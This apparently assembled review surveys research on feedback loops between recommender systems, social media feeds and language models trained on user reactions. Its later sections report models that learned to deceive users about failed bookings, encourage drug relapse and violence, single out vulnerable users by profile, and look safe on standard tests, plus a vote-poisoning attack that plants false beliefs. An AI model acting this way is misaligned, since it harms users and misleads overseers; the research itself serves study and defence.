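An appendix to the same paper has a simpler rule, in which each showing changes an interest μ to (1 + k)μ + b. With the same recommender and item, and with b = 0, an interest that starts at 1 grows to 117 after 50 showings if k = 0.1, but falls to 0.005 if k = −0.1. In general, a positive k drives the interest exponentially away from −b/k unless it starts exactly there, while a k between −2 and 0 makes it converge to that value.

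Psychology offers support for modeling repeated exposure as either increasing or decreasing a user's preference for content. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) names mere exposure, in which people come to like what they see often, and hedonic adaptation, in which they get used to it and the effect wears off. Much of the research on mere exposure used meaningless material, such as Japanese characters for people who don't speak Japanese, so it can't settle which effect applies to a feed. Each may apply to different posts.

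The user model can also shape a result less visibly. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) based their simulation on the real purchase histories of 1,021 Amazon customers and listening histories of 366 Last.fm users. Their simulated users take an item from the recommended list with a fixed probability, the adoption rate, and otherwise choose for themselves. The recommender retrains at regular intervals. At any fixed adoption rate, each individual's consumption became less varied over time, with every recommender and in both datasets. But at the end of the simulation, users with a higher adoption rate could appear to have more varied consumption, so a comparison at that date alone would have got the direction of the change wrong.

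Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the decline in variety to the feedback loop. But they found that the adoption rate mainly affected the level of variety and had little effect on how it changed over time, which would be surprising if the recommender caused the decline. Users who choose for themselves in this model draw 40% of their options from what is popular with everyone and another 40% from what they have often chosen before, so their consumption might narrow even without recommendations.

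### How training comes to reward changing users

The recommenders described so far changed users as a side effect. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked when training will favour a system because it changes its users. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in a system's inputs caused by its own outputs. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can gain by making its users more predictable, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to do this hidden if training would not lead the system to act on it, even though doing so would raise its score.

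Whether it stays hidden can depend on an outer loop around the ordinary training. In population-based training, many learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, the algorithm replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. The inner training may optimize only for the present step, but the outer loop selects learners using scores that earlier actions helped to produce.

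Krueger and colleagues isolated this effect in a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. Constant cooperation averages 0 points per step, and constant defection averages −½. The inner training counted only the current reward, so the intended result was defection. A learner that cooperated would be giving up reward now to improve its own future situation, as a recommender would by reshaping its users.

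Ordinary learners almost always defected. With population-based training they often cooperated, especially when the population was large and selection frequent. Another outer algorithm, which maximized total reward over an interval, produced cooperation only if the interval was longer than one step, whereas population-based training did so even at one step. Krueger and colleagues argue that this is because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, and so tends to be in a good position when selection comes. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs without any outer algorithm, though only from a specially chosen starting point.

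One simulation modelled a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article to a user raised that user type's interest in similar articles. It also changed how often users of that type visited, in proportion to their interest in the article. Users would change whatever the recommender showed them, so the simulation tested whether selecting recommenders for accuracy made them change more. It ran 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders and a round of selection every ten steps. Selection raised accuracy sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of visitors shift faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly changed their users more under selection than equally accurate ones did without it. Below 60%, recommenders under selection changed their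 users less.

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. Several learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, so when a learner changes its environment, another learner gets the benefit. In the game, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary learners, though with ten learners and selection at every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. On the simulated news site, context swapping did not significantly change the drift. The researchers think the copies had grown too different for one way of recommending to suit them all.

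The remedy also assumes that the copies don't affect one another, but on a social platform they would, because users given different versions of the model read each other's posts. Even if a company could rotate the versions perfectly among groups of users, this would only remove the reward for changing people, and the changes could still happen by accident.

An ordinary A/B test is also an outer loop. It can reward a version for changing its users even if that version was scored only on the current conversation during training.

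### Penalizing shifts in preference

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to predict such changes in users' preferences before deployment and penalize the recommender for causing them. They trained a neural network on logs of what older recommenders showed and what users chose. The network estimates each user's current preferences, using an assumed formula for how preferences lead to choices. It can then simulate how the same users' preferences would change under a new recommender.

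It is harder to decide which changes in a user's preferences are bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing two "safe" baselines they are willing to trust and treating large departures from them as suspect. One is that the user keeps her initial preferences. The other is the change she would undergo if the recommender showed her items at random, which they call the natural shift. They take the items she chose under the new recommender and estimate how engaging she would have found them with her baseline preferences. A recommender scores badly if she would enjoy those items only with the preferences it produced. The training objective gives equal weight to ordinary engagement and to the two baseline scores.

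To test this, they simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle, beginning near 130°. Users drift towards preferences that the content they expect to see would satisfy. Carroll and colleagues also made them choose less randomly near 80° and 270°, so a recommender could gain by moving them there. The training logs had 10,000 sequences of ten steps. The scores below are totals per sequence, with full knowledge of how the users change:

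| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By natural shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, planning for long-term engagement produced the most engagement and gathered users in one region of the circle. They ended up choosing content that would have had no value to them under their earlier preferences. The penalty reversed this. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting loss of engagement slight, but it was 30% of the long-term recommender's engagement, which is a large loss for a company that sells attention.

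In practice, the owner would have only the learned user model. When the long-term recommender trained on that model, its three scores, judged by the users' true preferences, added up to 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The learned model estimated these totals at 15.15 and 7.17. It ranked the two recommenders correctly but gave the harmful one, without the penalty, about twice its true score.

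Both baselines have weaknesses. If the baseline is people's initial preferences, a change of mind after a good argument counts as damage. The effect of a random feed depends on the available content, and in this simulation it also shifted users' preferences, away from the region where the unpenalized recommenders took them. If a model writes a large share of a platform's posts, a random feed will include those posts, so the "natural" shift will contain some of the model's influence that the baseline is supposed to reveal.

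### Recommenders built on language models

Recent simulations use language models as the users, the recommender or both. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, had the language model Qwen3-8B play 4,905 buyers of office products and 19,412 buyers of toys. In each of 15 cycles, the recommender showed every buyer five products, the buyer picked one, and the recommender retrained. Of the four recommenders tested, two were conventional and two generate a product's code piece by piece, much as a language model generates words.

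Each buyer saw a narrower range of categories in nearly every case. For office products, the average Jaccard index, which measures the overlap between two buyers' lists, ended at 0.223 and 0.138 with the conventional recommenders and at 0.108 and 0.064 with the generative ones. Two lists of five that share two products have an index of 0.25. For toys, the generative recommenders' advantage was less clear, and one of them ended with a higher index than both conventional ones. The buyers always had to choose one of the five products, so they could not reject them all.

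In *EchoTrace*, the closest of these simulations to a closed loop, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) retrained recommenders over five periods on data that included the recommendations themselves. In the main setting, the system added everything it recommended to each user's history as if the user had consumed it. In a second setting, half of the added items were ones the user really had consumed. With film data, one recommender built on a language model had its recall, the share of users' real choices that it recommended, fall by up to 6.19% in the main setting. With half real data, its recall rose by 23.74% over the same periods. This agrees with the theory that even a partial supply of fresh data keeps a loop anchored. The biases that Park and colleagues tracked weakened with real data but did not go away.

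Park and colleagues also looked at which item in a user's history the language model attended to most when it made a recommendation. For 86–92% of users, it was an item that the system had added earlier. The researchers suggest that the model comes to rely on its own output. When half the data was real, the figure was 45–65%. Halving the number of system-added items would by itself lower the figure to about 45%, so the drop could simply mean that the model attends to recent items, whatever their source.

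In another of their systems, GPT-4o wrote a profile of each user from the films the person had watched. It got the occupation wrong for 93% of users and labelled many as film critics, an occupation not in the dataset. The error rate was still above 93% in the fifth period. Nothing in a list of films contradicts a wrong occupation, so more viewing data could not correct the error. Users' reactions are similarly limited, because they can correct only the errors that people notice and respond to.

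### From choosing posts to writing them

Two of these mechanisms apply with little change to a model that writes posts. First, likes on its posts depend partly on where the feed put them, so the feedback mixes exposure with taste, the same problem Chaney and colleagues found. Second, selection among versions affects any system whose score depends on people it has already influenced, whether it picks videos or writes replies.

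Other results need more care when applied to language models, because a recommender can only promote what somebody has made. If nobody jeers at drivers, a recommender has no jeering posts to show, but a language model can write them. The language model also adds to the pool of items, which Jiang and colleagues treated as an independent source of novelty.

Simulations of recommender systems also measure a different outcome, namely what people see, choose or like. A recommender can push users to an extreme without having a position on anything. No simulation of a recommender includes the step in which users' reactions change what a language model favours.

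Most simulations of recommender systems represent an item as a number or a category, which leaves out its wording. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim et al., 2026) uses language models to simulate users who write posts and revise their opinions, on a scale from −1 to 1, after reading other users' posts. Recommending new connections or extra posts raised the average distance from neutral and the variance of opinions by up to 0.12, compared with no recommendations. No model was retrained during the simulation. The simulated users also responded differently to calm and aggressive posts that took the same position, a difference that the numerical opinion models tested in the paper could not represent.

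Language models are attractive as simulated readers for a model whose tone may drift, but they have their own built-in assumptions about how users behave. Anyone can change Jiang and colleagues' parameter k and see what happens, whereas a language model's tendency to be won over or put off by repetition is somewhere in its weights. If the writer and the simulated readers are similar models, they may also share tastes that people don't have.

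## Field experiments on social media feeds

Field experiments change what real people see on a platform and measure how they respond, so researchers don't have to assume how users behave. They can test whether people engage with what they value, which matters if likes and replies become a training reward. They can also test whether ranking changes people's opinions, which may in turn change the posts and reactions they later supply as training data.

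Researchers report many of these effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 SD means that a random treated person scores higher than a random untreated one 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. At 0.5 SD the figure is 64%.

### Engagement and stated preferences

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, then asked the person about all the tweets in random order. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the ranking from the user's own choice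 of whom to follow. At about that time, Twitter ranked tweets using predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for two minutes.

For each tweet, participants said whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, they slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the ranking to the chronological ones, by 0.06 SD. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 SD. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues conclude that the ranking reflects what people do more than what they say they want, particularly in politics.

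The political tweets that the ranking selected were 0.75 SD angrier and made readers 0.37 SD angrier. The ranking also selected tweets that were more partisan and more hostile towards the other political side, each by 0.24 SD. After reading the selected tweets, readers felt 0.17 SD worse about the other side and slightly better about their own. Most of these measures rely on readers' judgements, which their own politics may bias, but GPT-4 judged the tweets' content similarly.

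Engagement was therefore a somewhat useful guide to what people want, but it failed on politics. That failure would be especially harmful in a training reward, because a language model's values show most clearly in its answers to contested questions. The size of the problem would depend on which actions the owner counts as engagement. Milli and colleagues tested a mixture of ten, and a reward based only on likes might come closer to approval than one that also counts replies.

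Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each person said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, but almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, so a model trained on people's stated preferences could still learn to produce them.

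When several tweets had the same score, the researchers also tried choosing the ones without hostility towards the other side. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. But they had few tweets to choose from, and Twitter's ranking had selected about half of them. A platform with millions of posts might find more civil ones from the other side.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

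Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested whether hostile posts change their readers. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 X users, all Democrats or Republicans whose feeds contained at least 5% political content. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

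Feeds stayed unchanged for three days, then a browser extension altered the treated participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the reader's politics. Each experiment had its own control group.

The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.1 points warmer than the control group, and seeing more made them 2.5 points colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 for the first. But the two experiments are consistent with each other, and short surveys placed inside the feed gave similar results. Anger and sadness also changed while people were using the feed, but not in the survey afterwards.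 The shift in warmth is small on a 100-point scale, though Piccardi and colleagues equate it with about three years of change in American attitudes.

The treatments had no significant effect on how often people liked or reshared posts. Participants liked 4.2% of posts when the extension hid the hostile ones and 5.0% when it did not. The samples were too small to rule out a modest effect, but if there was none, a reward built on likes and reshares might not reflect the change in feeling at all.

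Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This suggests that a model rewarded for engagement would learn to bring up politics before it learned to be hostile. The finding fits poorly with that of Milli and colleagues, who found much angrier political tweets in Twitter's ranked feed. The two teams defined hostility differently and worked more than a year apart. Milli and colleagues also examined what the ranking selected, while the other team counted what participants did.

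A longer experiment produced a smaller change. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to the platforms' own ranking or to one of five alternatives from September 2024 to February 2025. Across the five alternatives, affective polarization, meaning dislike of the other party compared with one's own, fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between participants' ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points on the 100-point scale. The largest reductions came from a ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted insulting ones (0.042 SD) and from one that added news (0.044 SD).

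Stray and colleagues could change feeds only on desktop computers, but most people use social media on phones, so a platform that adopted these rankings might see larger effects. Only three of their ten main outcomes changed significantly, including time spent and user experience. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 SD. People's attitudes, their use of a platform and their satisfaction with it can move in different directions, so an owner who rewards a model for one cannot assume that the others will change in the same way.

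### Switching X's algorithm on and off

These experiments used rankings that researchers had designed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) instead tested the ranking X itself was using in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, and 76% of the 4,965 Americans in the experiment had been using the algorithmic one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. Some participants therefore switched the algorithm on, others switched it off, and the rest kept their old setting for comparison.

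The table gives the effects in standard deviations (SD). For the four opinion measures, a positive number means a more conservative position or, on Ukraine, a more pro-Russian one.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Opposition to the criminal investigations of Donald Trump | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
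| All policy and news opinions combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on significantly affected every outcome in the table except partisanship and polarization, while switching it off had no significant effect on any of them. Among people who began with the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed called the investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Republicans and independents appear to account for most of the change, though the sample is too small to confirm this.

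Chance is unlikely to explain why one group showed an effect and the other did not. If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, the combined measure would have fallen by 0.12. Instead, it rose by 0.017, with a margin of error of about 0.045 either way, based on the reported p-value.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed more posts by political activists (27% against 22%) and fewer from news outlets (11% against 27%). It also showed somewhat more conservative content. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds as well. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in those feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Users who turned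 the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so much of what they read stayed the same.

The groups may also have differed from the start, because people had chosen their original feeds. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics did not change the result, but people who choose a chronological feed may differ in ways the survey did not measure, such as a stronger wish for control.

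If the explanation is right, an owner cannot undo the effects of a bad ranking formula just by replacing it. Users would keep reading and reacting to the accounts they had found through the old formula, and a model trained on their reactions would learn from an audience that the formula had changed. Brown and colleagues added this kind of memory to the theory of retraining. For the same reason, the chronological feeds in Milli and colleagues' study probably contained some of the ranking's earlier influence, so the comparison may understate the ranking's effect.

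### Null results on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran several experiments that found no effect on political attitudes. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. The amount of political and untrustworthy content they saw rose on both platforms, while the amount of uncivil content fell on Facebook. Their political knowledge, polarization and other main attitudes did not change significantly. Stray and colleagues report that another of the experiments, which reduced reshared posts, also found no effect on polarization.

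*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on 23,377 Facebook users from September to December 2020. For the treated group, Facebook demoted all content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. Such content fell from 54% to 36% of what they saw. None of the eight main attitude measures changed significantly, and the results ruled out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on any of them.

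The treated users engaged with a larger fraction of the like-minded posts they still saw and a smaller fraction of posts from the other side. Their total engagement with like-minded posts fell, though, because they saw far fewer of them. An owner could account for the change in exposure by rewarding a model for reactions per view instead of total reactions, but in this experiment that rate also changed with the ranking.

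Experiments on YouTube have also found little effect. Liu and colleagues (2025) tested slanted recommendations on human participants and, according to their paper's title, found "limited polarization effects" from short-term exposure. Stray and colleagues place this work among studies of simulated platforms, whose results may not carry over to ordinary use. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used counterfactual bots, programs that reproduce a real person's viewing history and then choose videos by a fixed rule. Comparing the bots with the person helps separate the recommender's influence from the viewer's own choices. Gauthier and colleagues list the bot study among those that found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which a recommender mostly shows people content that matches their existing views.

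Other audits of YouTube have produced conflicting results. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one that used 100,000 automated accounts and found a filter bubble, strongest for right-leaning profiles, and a study of 800 political channels in which recommendations favoured mainstream and politically neutral content. Because bots have no opinions to change, studies that use them can show what a recommender offers but not whether it persuades anyone.

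### Why the results differ

The Facebook study that found no effect on polarization had enough participants to detect a small one. Nyhan and colleagues calculate that they could have detected a change in affective polarization of 0.019 SD, less than the 0.027 SD that Stray and colleagues found.

The treatments reduced exposure to hostile material by very different amounts. Demoting like-minded sources reduced uncivil content from 3.15% to 2.81% of views, or by about one post a day. Piccardi and colleagues moved 85 hostile posts a day down the average treated user's feed, although heavy users raise that average and the median was 22. The studies defined hostile and uncivil content differently, but the gap is still large. Politics also made up much less of the Facebook feed, at about 7% for the median user, compared with an average of 32% among the X users. In Stanford University's *Social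 media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025), Piccardi's team describes earlier interventions such as chronological ranking as blunt. On Facebook, chronological ranking reduced incivility but increased untrustworthy content, and the two effects may have offset each other.

The choice of outcome also explains part of the difference between the studies' results. Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarization even when people switched the algorithm on, which agrees with the Meta studies. Opinions on current issues did change, and they suggest that attachment to a party is too rigid to shift in a few weeks. A measure of polarization can also miss a shift that both sides make in the same direction, because the distance between them stays the same. For value drift in a language model, such a shared shift would matter as much as a widening gap.

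Most of the Meta participants had also used a ranked feed before the experiments began. If the effects of ranking persist through the accounts people follow, removing it for three months would have little measurable effect, as on X. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot measure the effects of earlier use, and that adding like-minded content might have a larger effect than removing it. Piccardi and colleagues did change existing users' attitudes by demoting hostile posts, but their extension did so for posts from every account, including those the user followed, so following those accounts could not bring the posts back to the top.

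Longer experiments did not consistently produce larger effects. A one-week experiment on X changed users' feelings, while a three-month experiment on Facebook had no detectable effect. Stray and colleagues found a smaller effect after several months than Piccardi and colleagues found after a week, but the two studies changed feeds in different ways, so this does not show that the effect fades over time.

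### One round in an otherwise unchanged platform

All of these experiments changed the ranking for a single period, and none followed a system through repeated retraining. That would have been very hard to do with such small groups, because their behaviour would have little effect on a recommender retrained on everyone's. The 23,377 people in Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, for example, were about one in 10,000 of Facebook's 231 million monthly users in the United States in late 2020.

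For the same reason, authors had no reason to write differently. If a platform demoted hostile posts for everyone, people who write for attention might produce fewer of them. Both Milli and colleagues and Stray and colleagues expect such changes to matter but say they could not measure them. In a closed loop the language model is one of the authors, so its values would drift through authors' response to ranking, which the field experiments leave out.

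We can also infer little about the total effect over many periods from a small effect in one. Suppose one round of ranking and retraining shifts users' opinions by 0.12 SD, and each round's shift causes a further shift in the next round that is a fraction r as large. The total approaches 0.12/(1 − r), which is 0.24 SD if r is one half and 1.2 SD if r is nine tenths. The experiment on X gives a plausible value for the first shift but not for r. To estimate r, a platform would have to keep groups of users apart and retrain a separate system on each group's data for several rounds.

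## Experiments that train or steer models by audience reactions

Laboratory experiments, unlike the field experiments, have retrained models on an audience's reactions. Most use other language models to simulate the audience. Simulated users are cheap enough for many rounds of training, and using them avoids exposing real people to the advice these models learn to give, some of which is dangerous.

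### Learning from thumbs up and thumbs down

The most detailed experiment on the reaction channel comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training, in four simulated settings:

- In therapy-style talks, the user describes a problem such as gambling, violence or drug use.
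- In bookings, the user wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see.
- In advice on actions, the user wonders whether to do something risky, makes a decision and reports back.
- In political talks, the user asks a question whose wording gives away their views.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, enough that training never used the same one twice. Each round then had four steps:

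1. The current model talked to simulated users.
2. A second language model, prompted to take the user's point of view, rated each answer from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. A training method called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) made the model more likely to write answers like the first group and less likely to write answers like the second.

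The next round then started from the updated model, and training continued until the ratings stopped rising. The experiment ran the reaction channel repeatedly, but the simulated users never changed and no conversation was used as training text for a new base model.

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded some kind of harmful answer. Before training, the model behaved almost entirely properly, apart from some of its advice on actions. Within a few rounds it began to give harmful answers, which became more extreme as training continued. It encouraged a chef who had once overdosed to take "a small hit" of heroin before a critic's visit. It told a couple that it had reserved their rooftop table after the booking tool had failed. When a transplant patient asked about skipping a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection, the model suggested he give himself a break. When asked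 whether political change sometimes needs violence, it agreed and praised Stalin. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

KTO can only reinforce answers that the model already sometimes gives, and a safety-trained model rarely recommends heroin. Williams and colleagues suggest that training responded to slight differences between acceptable answers. A slightly more sympathetic reply gets a slightly better rating, the next round starts from the updated model, and the model gradually moves towards answers it would never have given at the start.

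Asking the model to reason in writing before it answered almost never stopped the harmful advice. The reasoning mostly justified whatever training had rewarded, though it occasionally looked like a plan to manipulate the user.

### Singling out vulnerable users

Not everyone in a therapy-style conversation is likely to reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues split the users into a vulnerable group, who rated the model highly for encouraging their harmful plans, and a group who did not. The model could read a short profile of each user, similar to the memory feature in some chatbots. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else suitable advice.

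In one pair of test conversations, the same restaurant owner described shouting at his staff and his wife. His profile differed between the two only in character traits. When the profile described him as open to feedback, the model praised his honesty and asked about the causes of his anger. When it described him as trusting the chatbot completely, the model advised him to yell more often.

The profile matters so much because it lets the model tell the two groups apart. Without it, the model would have lost far more in ratings from the majority than it gained from the minority. A model trained only on vulnerable users got an average of 1.4 out of 10 from the other group, compared with 6.8 for the original model. The majority gave the model trained with 2% vulnerable users 7.1, slightly more than the original, so a company that tracked average satisfaction would see an improvement.

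These profiles were blunt, and some came close to describing the user as gullible. In follow-up tests, where half the users were vulnerable, the model also learned from arbitrary cues. It learned faster when vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue than when the profiles described gullibility. With no profile and only subtle differences in the first message, it struggled to tell the groups apart until it had seen a second message. In the two hardest versions, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others. None of these follow-ups used a 2% minority, so they don't show whether a model can learn a subtle cue from so few examples.

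Paid annotators are harder to single out because the model usually has no information about them. On a social platform, it may be able to read the past posts of the account it is answering. But its replies there are public, so people outside the vulnerable group can object to them. Those objections would help less if the feed showed the replies mainly to like-minded users.

### Why standard tests missed the change

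Williams and colleagues ran three standard tests before and after training. The first measures whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests one. The second measures whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user claims to like it. The third has the model complete sentences and checks the results for toxic language. Higher scores are worse:

| Model | Quiz answers | Praise | Toxicity |
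|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users vulnerable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% of users vulnerable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, all vulnerable, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The model trained with the 2% minority looked no worse than the original on the tests. The tests contained no user profiles, so they didn't trigger the behaviour. They also covered the wrong subject matter, because a quiz question gives a model no opportunity to endorse a relapse, and a supportive message endorsing one may contain no toxic language.

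The last row is more worrying. Williams and colleagues mixed examples of safe and unsafe answers into every round of training. In some runs, these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. They did little to reduce harmful advice in therapy-style conversations, but they improved all three test scores. A developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the model was safer than before it learned from users.

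### Filtering the feedback

A company could also use a second model to remove bad conversations before training. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for this and tried four versions. One asked it in general terms whether the answers were harmful, and another gave it a list of principles. A third scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed conversations that scored above 2. The fourth kept the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do.

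Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting, and with bookings it backfired. The filter stopped the model from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, so the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user who wanted a film festival pass had mentioned some doubts about subtitles. After the booking tool failed, the filtered model didn't mention the error and suggested trying subtitles on a shorter film first. The user would eventually have discovered that a claimed booking didn't exist, but might never realize that this suggestion was deceptive.

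In bookings and advice on actions, the filter missed much of the subtler manipulation, even though the instructions for bookings listed hiding errors as deception. In therapy-style and political talks, the filter worked and the remaining conversations were mostly harmless, yet a model trained on them still learned to give harmful answers, probably by extrapolating from borderline cases. Removing every harmful example from the data would not have been enough, because if the more indulgent of two acceptable answers keeps getting the better rating, training pushes the model toward indulgence, even beyond what the filter would allow.

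### Competing for votes, sales and likes

Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward specific failings. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used a more neutral audience. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to sell products, campaign for election candidates and write social media posts about news articles. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on each pair of messages and picked one. In the social media task, they picked the post they would "like", and El and Zou instructed the models to win as many likes as possible while staying faithful to the facts.

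One training method taught the model to imitate the messages that most of the audience had picked. The other, text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked for harmful content in messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version minus 50%, in percentage points.

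| Task and model | Gain | Content measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | | Populist language | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| | | Populist language | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
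| | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but from low starting points. The paper's abstract reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is correct for Qwen and amounts to about 32 more posts in 1,024. For sales and elections, the abstract pairs gains with harms from different models or training methods. For example, the 6.3% rise in sales comes from Llama trained by imitation, while the 14% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama trained with text feedback.

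"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here, because the check looked only for numbers in a message that were missing from the source. One post about a bombing in Quetta gave 80 deaths where the article reported at least 78. The check would catch that but miss an invented quotation. It would also flag a correct figure that the model had drawn from elsewhere.

Llama's social media posts were an exception, winning more likes while containing fewer invented figures. The harms also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by short biographies. The trained models again won more often, and populist language and misleading sales pitches increased. But invented figures in campaign messages did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

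Some of the increase may come from the fine-tuning itself, regardless of which messages the model was trained on. Comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen messages would show how much, but El and Zou compared their trained models only with the untrained ones and with each other.

They also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service, which rejected the election task as unsafe. It accepted sales and social media.

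### When one user's votes change everyone's answers

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what a single malicious user could achieve by writing prompts and voting on the answers, with no access to the company's systems. Unlike the audiences described so far, this user was deliberately trying to influence the model. The researchers simulated the user's votes, mixed them with ordinary feedback and trained a small open model, Zephyr-7B, on the combined data.

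When the hostile votes made up 10% of 2,000 examples, the model became much more likely to accept a false claim about an invented animal. It chose the false statement over the true one 5% of the time before training and 51% to 65% of the time afterwards. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed. Everyone who used the updated model would get the altered answers, including people who had never seen the attacker's conversations.

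Ordinary votes did little to dilute the attack. With 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose a false piece of financial news 73% of the time, up from 34%. Hillel and colleagues think the attacker's votes all move the model in one direction, while other people's votes concern other subjects and so don't counteract them. However, they tested no more than 10,000 ordinary examples, and a large company may collect far more and screen them.

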